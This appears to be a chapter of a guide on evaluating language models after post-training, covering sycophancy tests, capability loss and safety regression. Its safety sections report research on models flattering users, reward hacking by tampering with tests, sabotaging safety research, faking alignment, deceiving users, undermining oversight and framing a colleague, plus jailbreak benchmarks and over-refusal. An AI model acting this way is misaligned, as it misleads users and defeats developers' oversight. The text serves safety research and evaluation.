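### Immediate choice and later benefit

A preference test records what someone chooses after reading an answer or having a short conversation, but whether the answer served them well may depend on what happens weeks later. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) measured both in separate experiments.

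In one study, 500 people had short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots and chose the one they most wanted to continue with. One chatbot affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. The affirming chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of people, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice.

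In the other experiment, 1,364 people either used one of these chatbots every other day for three weeks or used none. Those who used the affirming chatbot finished less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, and the researchers had labelled this measure exploratory in advance. They found no effect on time spent with other people or on intellectual humility.

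Throughout the three weeks, people found the affirming chatbot more helpful than the neutral one and felt better after using it. This is a problem for OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, because a developer who asks only how satisfied people are with the assistant may get the same answer after three weeks as on the first day. Ibrahim and colleagues had to ask about the rest of people's lives to detect this kind of harm.

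The users didn't necessarily choose wrongly. Feeling understood is a real benefit, and someone who wants comfort after a bad day may not need an argument. But the developer can't use a preference score to tell that person apart from someone who is about to invest their savings in a bad plan.

### The case for keeping preference data

Preference data is still probably the best signal for open-ended help, which has no answer key. OpenAI calls thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. User feedback also helped reveal the GPT-4o problem after release, and the expert testers who noticed something off before release were also reporting how the model felt to use.

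Dropping preference data would therefore remove useful information, and the developer would still need another way to judge open-ended answers. It is better to keep the data and add tests for the faults that users are likely to reward.

Evaluators can test for sycophancy even where there is no correct answer, by changing only what the user says. In one test, Naveed and Fain asked models for feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical work, with and without a comment from the user. GPT-4o judged which feedback was more positive. The table shows how often GPT-4o picked the feedback given after the comment, excluding ties. A model whose feedback was unaffected by the comment would score about 50%.

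| User's comment | Objective | No persona prompt | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I really like" the work | 65.2% | 94.7% | 91.6% | 90.4% |
| "I wrote" the work | 64.4% | 79.5% | 81.1% | 80.8% |
| "I really dislike" the work | 7.1% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| "I did not write" the work | 48.0% | 45.6% | 39.1% | 37.6% |

No persona gave consistent feedback, though the work was the same each time. Even the objective persona became much more critical when the user disliked the work.

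In another test, the model reads the same conflict told from each side in turn and judges whether the narrator is at fault. A model that finds neither narrator at fault has probably sided with whoever was asking. The model cleared both narrators in 24.6% of 1,591 pairs with no persona prompt, and in 62.7% with the strongly sycophantic persona.

Developers need more than one of these tests. The model with no persona prompt reacted more strongly to a user's liking for a piece of work than either sycophantic persona, but it was much better at keeping to a correct answer under pressure. Results also depend on the kind of pressure. When a user asked whether the model was sure, the strongly sycophantic persona wrongly changed its answer in only 15.4% of cases, but its accuracy was 8.7% after repeated challenges on TruthfulQA. The tests should also include users who are right, because otherwise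 a model that contradicts everybody would do well.

When answers can be checked, developers can measure how often raters approve of wrong answers before and after training. If that rate rises, a higher win rate may mean only that the model has become more persuasive. Raters also need enough time and information to find mistakes.

If the training reward includes users' thumbs ratings or votes, the final comparison needs a different source of judgment, such as experts who look for flattery and unsupported claims. For an assistant that gives personal advice, evaluators can ask users some weeks later what they did with the advice and how it turned out.

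## Which general capabilities does post-training damage?

Post-training can damage almost any skill that its data doesn't exercise. In recent experiments, the largest losses were in following precise instructions, writing code, solving maths problems and replying in the user's language. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests usually fell less. A preference test can miss these losses, because few of its prompts may need the lost skill and people may still prefer the post-trained model's answers to the rest.

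### The alignment tax

The best-known early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made in 2022 by training GPT-3 on example answers and then with RLHF (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). People preferred the largest finished model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but RLHF had lowered scores on several public language tests. The paper calls this an "alignment tax", meaning ability that a model loses when it is trained to be more helpful.

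The table shows the 175-billion-parameter model's results on two of these tests. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the ending that best fits a short description. In DROP, it answers questions about a passage, and many of the questions require counting or arithmetic. The DROP score measures the overlap between the model's words and the correct answer.

| Version | HellaSwag | DROP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 78.1 | 27.5 |
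| After supervised fine-tuning | 75.3 | 15.8 |
| After RLHF | 74.3 | 13.1 |
| After RLHF with pretraining text mixed in | 80.7 | 15.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss on DROP, before any preference training. (Some of it may come from the scoring, since a correct answer in a full sentence overlaps less with a one-word key.)

The last row shows the finished model. During RLHF, Ouyang and colleagues also kept training it to predict text from GPT-3's pretraining data. This raised the HellaSwag score above its original level but recovered only about 2 of the 14 points lost on DROP. In a separate sweep, the right amount of pretraining text reversed the losses on DROP and on SQuAD, another reading test, and lowered reward only slightly. Strengthening the KL penalty instead lowered reward much more and never fully restored either score.

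### Why learning one task affects others

A model uses the same parameters for every task. An update that makes good chemistry answers more probable may also change parameters the model uses to write code, and nothing in the chemistry data corrects the damage. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

How much post-training has to change a model depends partly on who wrote the training answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning can raise this to 100% by removing the wrong answers and keeping the right ones in their old proportions, which gives a KL divergence from the starting model of −log 0.6, or about 0.5 nats. Supervised fine-tuning can also reach 100% by teaching the model one particular correct answer. If the starting model would have written that answer once in 10,000 attempts, the KL divergence is log 10,000,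 or about 9.2 nats.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that this difference explains why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on maths, science questions or tool use, with dozens of settings for each method, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. As the new skill improved, those scores hardly changed with reinforcement learning, even without a KL penalty, but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply after maths training.

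KL divergence on the new task's prompts explained about 71% of the variation in forgetting among these models, and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment. In the image experiment, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the starting model's own predictions, so the choice of training answers mattered more than the algorithm.

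The link with KL divergence isn't reliable enough to replace capability tests. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found in *Retaining by Doing* that it did not always hold in their experiments. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning disrupted more of the model's existing circuits than reinforcement learning did, but also taught it the new task faster.

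### How much each method forgets

Chen and colleagues trained models on one task at a time and measured the average change on the others. They did supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and reinforcement learning with GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In the third task, Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target number.

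| Model and new task | Fine-tuning: new task | Fine-tuning: other tests | GRPO: new task | GRPO: other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
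| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

The "other tests" include two safety tests, so these averages don't measure capability alone, but the gap between the methods is still very large. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the model learning from its own current answers. The model forgot little or nothing when they had it write new answers at the start of each pass through the data and fine-tuned it on the correct ones.

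Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) dispute how much of the gap comes from the method. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, they repeated the experiment in the table's second row, where Llama had lost 38.5 points on other tests after fine-tuning on MMLU. They lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, and used fewer examples per update. Supervised fine-tuning then matched GRPO's gain on MMLU with essentially no loss on the other tests.

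A 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model showed the same pattern when trained to use tools. With a gentler training setting, it scored only 1.0 point lower on the new task and 9.3 points higher on the old ones. On science questions, choosing settings by the new task alone raised the score on that task by 2.2 points but lowered scores on other tasks by 7.1 points. Many earlier comparisons between methods may therefore partly reflect poor choices of settings.

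Good settings did not always prevent damage to other capabilities. In training on US bar-exam questions, supervised fine-tuning with the best compromise between gains and losses gained 23.3 points on the questions and lost 9.9 elsewhere. A method that learns from the model's own answers gained 26.7 and lost 5.4.

A lower learning rate doesn't always do less damage to existing capabilities. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model trained on worked reasoning. Before this training, the model scored 64.2 on IFEval. One pass through the data at the higher learning rate lowered this to 54.3, while two passes at a fifth of that rate lowered it to 41.6. The model trained at the lower rate also improved less on competition maths. Perhaps a half-learned reasoning style disrupts other answers more than a fully learned one, but these scores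 don't test that explanation. A developer has to try several settings and measure old skills as well as new ones.

### Answer formats in the wrong place

Sometimes a model uses the format of its training answers in tasks where that format makes no sense. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained models to estimate the nutrients in a meal from an English description. When a user wrote "Hello, world!", one of these models replied with an amount of carbohydrate.

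The study compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. Sixteen were widely downloaded models for maths or coding, and the other three were the nutrition models. The table gives average scores before and after fine-tuning.

| Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 11.3 | 56.0 |
| Maths | IFEval | 71.3 | 52.7 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.1 | 55.5 |
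| Coding | IFEval | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| Coding | CoQA (questions in conversation) | 95.9 | 62.2 |
| Nutrition | Recognising that a prompt isn't about food | 98.8 | 22.6 |
| Nutrition | Replying in the language of the question | 77.3 | 1.9 |

General scores fell by 33.2 points on average. These models were specialists, so the drop is a poor estimate of how a well-mixed training set would affect a general assistant. But the models also got worse at parts of tasks within their specialty. On maths problems with formatting rules, such as writing only in lowercase, correct solutions rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, while the score for obeying the rules fell from 50.1 to 21.3.

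Post-training can damage a model's capabilities even when the training examples contain no mistakes. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows mathematically, for a simple classifier, that learning a task's preferred style from correct examples can change predictions that were already correct.

### Fewer kinds of answer

Reinforcement learning can also narrow the range of answers a model gives. Researchers measure one form of this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability m on each independent attempt, then

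pass@k = 1 − (1 − m)^k

Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 30% of the time, so its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@10 (the chance that at least one of ten attempts is correct) is 97%. If training makes it solve five of the problems every time and the other five never, its pass@1 rises to 50% but its pass@10 falls to 50%. A user who wants one answer is better off on average, but a developer who planned to sample several answers and check them, or to continue reinforcement learning on the unsolved problems, is worse off because the model no longer produces any correct answers to five of them.

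*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) identifies one cause of forgetting. GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt when the sampled answers are all right or all wrong. Once the model consistently answers a prompt correctly, that prompt stops contributing to training, and updates from other prompts can undo what the model learned. If the model then stops producing correct answers to that prompt altogether, GRPO has none to reinforce.

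To isolate this effect, they saved the successful answers from a reinforcement-learning run. They then fine-tuned one fresh copy of the model on these answers in their original order and another in random order. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on maths, the original order gave a pass@1 of 23.2% and a pass@64 of 51.9%, compared with 26.0% and 59.4% for random order. Pass@64 was lower with the original order in five of the six combinations of model and task.

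The average also hid losses on individual prompts. With the original order, each prompt's score rose by an average of 15.6 points from the start to its best checkpoint, but the model lost 7.9 of those points by the end of training. Noise inflates both numbers because it affects which checkpoint looks best. Mixing earlier successes back into training raised pass@64 by 7.2 points. Shen and colleagues report that this kind of replay also reduced forgetting in reinforcement learning itself.

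Pass@k works only for tasks with checkable answers. For creative writing or brainstorming, a developer can sample many answers to the same prompt before and after training and count the distinct ideas in each set.

### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Confidence can mean a percentage the model writes in its answer, or the probability it gives to the option it chooses. Suppose a model gives its chosen answers an average probability of 70% and gets 70 out of 100 right. After training, it gives them 95% and gets 74 right. Accuracy has improved by 4 points, but the model is now overconfident by 21 points.

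To measure calibration, evaluators group answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. Preference training could increase this error if raters favour confident answers. A reward based only on correctness could too, because it is the same for a correct guess as for a correct answer the model had good reason to give.

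In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues saw a hint of this on tests that compare stereotyped sentences with alternatives. Their trained models seemed more certain of their choices, stereotyped or not. That is weak evidence about calibration, since these tests don't measure whether confidence matches accuracy. The comparisons of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning above report accuracy, so they don't show which method harms calibration more. A developer whose users rely on the model's confidence, for example to decide which answers a person should check, needs to test calibration directly.

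### Losses caused by the scoring

A score can also be low because the test doesn't suit the model. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) tested Gemma4-E2B, a small chat-tuned model, on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. The harness presented each question as plain text, without the chat format, and checked which option the model assigned the highest probability as a continuation. The model scored 0.290, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing.

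Yamamoto and Kawahara then trained the model further on plain text about facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer played for. Its MMLU score rose to 0.528. Such text can't have taught the model that much about law or chemistry. They concluded that it had made the model continue text in the ordinary way again, which the test required. A programming error was unlikely to explain the low score before this training, because two software packages gave almost the same result.

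The same harness could make chat tuning look very damaging if a developer used it to compare a base model with the assistant made from it. The developer has to test both checkpoints in the same way, using a method that suits both. They can test each checkpoint in its natural format as well as in a shared one. A loss that appears only in a format users will never see shouldn't block a release.

Other losses are harder to dismiss. In the same paper, training Llama 3 8B on text about a set of stories left HellaSwag almost unchanged, at 76.4 compared with 75.7, but lowered the GSM8K maths score from 75.6 to 53.1. The GSM8K grader required an exact answer format, but that probably doesn't explain the whole loss, because the score also fell from 77.3 to 51.8 in another experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and a more flexible grader. The models may have stopped writing out their working, which would be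 a fault for users even if the underlying knowledge remained.

To check whether a lower score reflects lost knowledge, evaluators can read the failed answers, count how many the grader couldn't interpret, and ask the questions again with explicit format instructions. They can also turn the questions into multiple choice, as Joshi and colleagues suggest. If the model can choose the right answer but not produce it, it has probably kept some of the knowledge.

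### Choosing the tests

Capability tests should focus on skills that the training did not target. After maths training, another maths test shows whether the new skill generalizes, but the developer also needs to test code, reading and general knowledge. The test suite in *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (Shbita, Hind and colleagues, 2026) is a reasonable example to follow. It covers general knowledge and reasoning, instruction-following, maths, code, tool calling and several languages, with more than one benchmark for most of them, and tests safety separately. The paper compared an unusual post-training format with ordinary post-training. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the capability average was only 1.4 points lower with the unusual format, but the maths score was 4.5 points lower.

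One test per skill may be too few. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports how fine-tuning on LIMO, a set of worked maths problems, changed the MMLU-Pro scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The engineering score fell by 12.0%, physics by 5.7%, maths by 0.9% and business by 0.1%. The average fall over the 14 subjects was about 2.7%. A developer who tested only business and history would have seen almost no damage.

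The measured damage depends on the test's format as well as its subject. In the experiments by Joshi and colleagues, most of the loss was on tests where the model had to write an answer, such as code, maths and instruction-following. Multiple-choice scores stayed comparatively stable, so a suite of only multiple-choice questions would have missed most of the loss.

A test can also miss a loss of ability if it is too hard or too easy for the starting model. A model that is already guessing can't score much lower, and one that gets 99% on easy arithmetic may lose a good deal of mathematical ability before it starts failing those questions. Tests are most useful for detecting losses when the starting model gets perhaps half to four-fifths of the questions right, though an easy test can still catch a complete breakdown.

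The rest of the suite depends on who will use the model. An assistant for customers in several countries needs test questions in their languages, with a check on the language of the reply. A model that reads contracts needs tests on long documents, with the relevant clause in different places. Shbita and colleagues fine-tuned on sequences of 4,096 tokens and list no long-document benchmark, so their results wouldn't show a loss there. An agent needs tests on whole tasks with real tools, since one badly formatted call can end a task the model could otherwise complete. Some tests should combine a new skill with an old one, as the maths problems with formatting rules do.

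Running all of these tests at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute. Joshi and colleagues used one task to find three tests that worked, covering knowledge, maths and refusals. On two further tasks, choosing settings with those three tests gave the same result as using their full set of nine. Such a subset is useful for choosing settings, but it wouldn't reveal that a model had stopped answering in French, so the full suite should run at the end of each stage. Even then, models with similar scores can behave differently after further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) describe checkpoints that scored within about a point of each other but lost very different amounts of refusal behaviour under identical further training.

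### Has the tax vanished in large models?

To measure the alignment tax, a developer has to compare the same model before and after a training stage, skill by skill. Each new generation of assistants scores higher than the last on most capability tests, but better pretraining contributes to those gains, so they don't show that the tax has disappeared.

Size alone doesn't prevent large losses. InstructGPT had 175 billion parameters. Joshi and colleagues saw catastrophic forgetting at 14 billion parameters under some settings, and one coding model of that size in the study by Tang and colleagues lost 73.4 points on CoQA. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), whose experiments included a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, also reports severe losses from ordinary fine-tuning and smaller losses when the training limited how much the model could change.

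There is good evidence that developers can often avoid most of the damage. GRPO caused almost no loss on other tests in five of the six cases in the table above, and supervised fine-tuning with carefully chosen settings did nearly as little damage on several tasks. Those experiments used models of at most 14 billion parameters and usually taught one skill at a time. Shenfeld and colleagues say it is unknown how forgetting behaves at the largest scales. Developers of the largest models rarely publish scores from before and after each stage, so outsiders can't tell whether those models avoid the damage or whether other improvements hide it.

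## Why must safety be measured again after every training stage?

A model that is safe at the end of one training stage may be unsafe after the next, even if the new data contains nothing harmful. Later training can weaken a model's refusals just as it can weaken its maths or coding skills. It can also make a model misbehave when the user hasn't asked for anything harmful, and a test of refusals won't detect that.

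### Ordinary data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained two chat models for one pass through the data on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions and answers. The table shows the share of answers to harmful requests that GPT-4 put in the most harmful of five grades, before and after this training.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
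|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

(The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own system prompt, which the researchers used both before and after training.)

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage to safety worse. The models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests, so a test that covers only a few kinds of harm could miss much of the damage.

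Adding refusal examples to the Alpaca training data only partly helped. After training, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses was 21.8% with 250 refusal examples and 22.1% with 1,000, still four times the rate before training.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In February 2025, researchers reported that a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour began to misbehave in unrelated conversations. They called this effect emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) give a fuller account in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

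Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model eight selected open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

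Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than the code itself.

The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a developer who ran only a refusal test would have found little wrong with them. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but didn't show the same broad misbehaviour. A developer therefore has to test for both compliance with harmful requests and broader misbehaviour.

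The wording of the questions also affects the results. Misaligned answers were more common when a question asked for a reply in a code format, as in the training data. Some models that had seemed fine on ordinary questions misbehaved in that format. After training a model on code, a developer should therefore put some of the safety questions in a coding context.

These experiments used extreme data in which every example was bad. Betley and colleagues report that a follow-up study found the effect only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, so a few careless answers in a large dataset probably wouldn't cause it. They also acknowledge that their questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

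Reading through the data does not reliably rule the problem out. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence that contained a number from a list of those with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned.

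### Models that learn to cheat

In 2025, Anthropic reported that reward hacking, such as tampering with the tests that check a coding agent's work, could lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. Its researchers gave models descriptions of loopholes in the company's real training environments, in prompts or made-up documents. Models that learned to exploit the loopholes also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims.

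Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that after training on examples of reward hacking, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini were more likely to deceive users about tools and to undermine oversight.

Attempts to reproduce Anthropic's finding with open models have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters at the UK's AI Security Institute. When the prompt described the loopholes, every model learned to use them under most settings, but broader misalignment was inconsistent. In the four worst runs with such prompts, the average rate of misalignment across six tests was between 4.0% and 6.4%.

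Results on individual tests could be much worse. In one test, the model works as a trading assistant and can gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. A 7-billion-parameter model that had learned about the loopholes from documents did this in 65% of attempts. A second model, trained the same way but with a different random seed, did it in 39%. A developer who repeats the same training therefore can't assume that the new model will be as safe as the last one.

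Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, saw almost no spread at all. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on a more varied set of coding tasks and let the models find the loopholes themselves. Both cheated often, sometimes in new settings, but they scored about zero on nearly all of Anthropic's misalignment tests. (The exception was a test that Kimi sometimes failed even before this training.)

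Both models became misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on bad examples, so they aren't immune to misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that reading about reward hacking beforehand may lead a model to associate it with malice. Their training may also have been too short or too weak.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) did reproduce the effect in Llama 3.3 70B, and it shows why tests run before a training stage are a poor substitute for tests run after it. Jose and Stastny tried to stop the misbehaviour from spreading by first training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as acceptable and useful. This seemed to work. The model approved of reward hacking when they asked about it directly, when they gave it related tasks, and when they argued against reward hacking.

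The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which rewarded cheating. Runs that began with the documents ended with overall misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55 (higher is worse), compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs without them. The documents had apparently made the problem worse, though every check before reinforcement learning suggested that the model had learned their message.

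A much simpler fix was to say in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated, but its misalignment score stayed close to that of models that had never learned to cheat.

### Safety training that lasts

Later training doesn't always undo safety. Plaut tested this with ToolEmu's simulated agent tasks, where safety mostly means taking care rather than refusing. In one task, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's medication but doesn't give the new dose. A safe agent would ask for the dose, but one of the models guessed it and updated the record.

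All the open models tended to act at the first opportunity, so there was little safe behaviour for later training to damage. Plaut therefore trained four of them for safety first and for helpfulness afterwards, and measured how much of the improvement survived:

persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

Suppose the safety score, out of 3, is 2.4 after both stages (S_both), 1.4 after helpfulness training alone (S_help) and 2.6 after safety training alone (S_safe). Persistence is then (2.4 − 1.4) / (2.6 − 1.4) = 1.0 / 1.2, or 83%.

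The real average was 84%, with a range from 64% to about 100% depending on the model and on β, the strength of the KL penalty. When the order was reversed, safety training removed almost all of the gain in helpfulness.

This is good evidence that safety can last, but it comes from one benchmark, one training method and models of at most 14 billion parameters. The helpfulness training may also have been too weak to do much damage, which Plaut considers unlikely but hasn't ruled out. A developer who got the 64% result would have needed to test again to find out that a third of the improvement was gone.

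Teaching a model safe behaviour earlier may help that behaviour last through later training. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and post-training that taught small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models to reason about safety, using material the models had written themselves. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the share of malicious requests that succeeded fell from 25.4% to 4.9%. The models given this extra training kept most of their safety through later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on purely general data, while the ordinary base models became less safe when their fine-tuning contained less safety data.

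Jose and Stastny cite a less successful attempt, a 2026 study by Korbak and colleagues in which the effects of a similar early stage often did not last through further post-training.

### Six safety tests at three stages

In one ordinary post-training project, Tülu 3, the developers ran the same six safety tests after each stage. The scores for the 8-billion-parameter model are percentages of correct behaviour. "Disguised" requests are phrased to get around a model's refusals.

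| Test | Requests | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | harmful | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 |
| WildGuardTest | plain and disguised | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 |
| JailbreakTrigger | disguised, harmful | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 |
| Do-Anything-Now | disguised, harmful | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| WildJailbreakTest | disguised, harmful and harmless | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
| XSTest | harmful, and harmless lookalikes | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
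| Average | | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

The average fell by 7.6 points, but most of the drop came from disguised requests. On the 300 Do-Anything-Now prompts, failures rose from 35 to 114. A developer who tested only HarmBench and WildGuardTest would have seen a drop of a few points at most.

The final stage trained the model only on maths and precise instructions, but its score on Do-Anything-Now still fell by another 7.7 points. The 70-billion-parameter model's score on that test similarly fell from 93.7 to 67.7 over the two stages.

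Releasing the model was still defensible, because Meta's own post-trained version of the same 8-billion-parameter base model averaged 75.2 on these tests. But the score of 93.1 came from a checkpoint that most people would never use, so quoting it for the finished model would have been misleading.

### Refusing too little and refusing too much

The score rose on only one of the six tests, XSTest. The model was refusing less on the other tests, so the improvement probably came from XSTest's harmless prompts. If so, preference tuning made the model less likely to refuse legitimate questions but also easier to misuse.

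The combined score can't confirm this. Suppose one model refuses 195 of the 200 harmful prompts and answers 212 of the 250 harmless ones, while another refuses 165 and answers 242. Both behave correctly on 407 of 450 prompts and score 90.4%, but the first wrongly refuses 38 harmless requests and the second complies with 35 harmful ones.

A developer should report both the share of harmful requests the model complies with and the share of harmless requests it refuses, because it is easy to improve either one by making the other worse.

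A similar conflict occurs in agents. Across all of Plaut's training runs, models that became safer generally became less helpful, even though the training data included attempts that scored well on both. An agent that always stops to ask permission would score very well on a safety test, but it would be tiresome to work with.

### When the safety score is wrong

Repeating a safety test is of little use if the test stops working after the model changes. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports several ways this can happen. The team, at the National Research Council of Canada, fine-tuned four small chat models on five harmless datasets, with four combinations of settings for each, and tested them after each of five passes through the data.

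Their safety test combined 1,840 harmful prompts from four sets. Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, judged whether each answer was harmful, and a model from the makers of SORRY-Bench judged whether it complied with the request.

The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard called harmful. For each dataset, it uses the checkpoint that was most accurate on the new task, since that is the one a developer would probably keep. (Alpaca, the fifth dataset, has no accuracy score.)

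| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| GSM8K, maths problems | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science10k, science with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| ARC, multiple-choice science | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |

Fine-tuning on multiple-choice science data made the two Qwen models much less useful in conversation, but Llama Guard's labels made them look dangerous. When the researchers read the answers, they found that many were single letters, because the models had learned to reply to everything that way, including requests for help with a crime. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe, although a lone "C" can't help anyone do harm.

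To catch such cases, Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity alongside safety. Perplexity is high when another language model assigns a text low probability, which is a sign of incoherent answers. Reading a few dozen replies would also have revealed the problem. Such a model still needs a safety test, but with questions in the format it will be used for.

Even when the model's answers were coherent, the two evaluators could give opposite results about whether it had become safer. As the smallest Llama model was trained on Alpaca, it gave fewer harmful answers but complied with more requests. This can happen because a model can respond to a risky question with general information and a warning. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the developer wants the model to do.

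The measured change in safety also depended on the choice of prompts. After training on GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was clearly safer than at the start when tested on prompts from SORRY-Bench, but less safe when tested on prompts selected from BeaverTails for obviously harmful intent. A team that ran only one of these sets could have reported in good faith that safety had improved or that it had declined, depending on the set.

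Apart from the ARC results, safety declined less here than in the 2023 experiments, and Qwen3 4B improved. Timing may explain part of the difference. The main 2023 results came after a single training pass, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally got worse during the first one or two passes and then recovered, for reasons they don't know. They also tested only harmful prompts, so Qwen3 4B may have improved partly by becoming more likely to refuse any request, including harmless ones.

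Methods meant to protect safety need the same testing. SafeLoRA, which adjusts a fine-tuned model's weights to preserve its safety training, usually reduced harmful answers. But for Qwen3 8B on Science10k, the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint gave harmful answers 9.7% of the time, compared with 5.7% for ordinary fine-tuning, and was also slightly less accurate.

### What safety benchmarks measure

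A safety score can also rise because the model has become more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared many models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with general capability. They use the term safetywashing for presenting capability gains as progress in safety.

Suppose that, across existing models, a 10-point increase in capability usually goes with a 6-point increase on a truthfulness test. If a safety training stage raises capability by 5 points and truthfulness by 3, truthfulness has risen only as much as the capability gain would predict. Users still benefit from the more accurate answers, but the developer has no evidence that the safety training did anything, or that the model would do better on a kind of safety that doesn't improve with capability.

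Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked at how safety benchmarks relate to one another. They gave 192 models about 5,000 questions from eight benchmarks, and analysed the results with a method from human exams. It estimates the chance that model m gives the desired answer to question j as

P = σ(a_j(θ_m − b_j))

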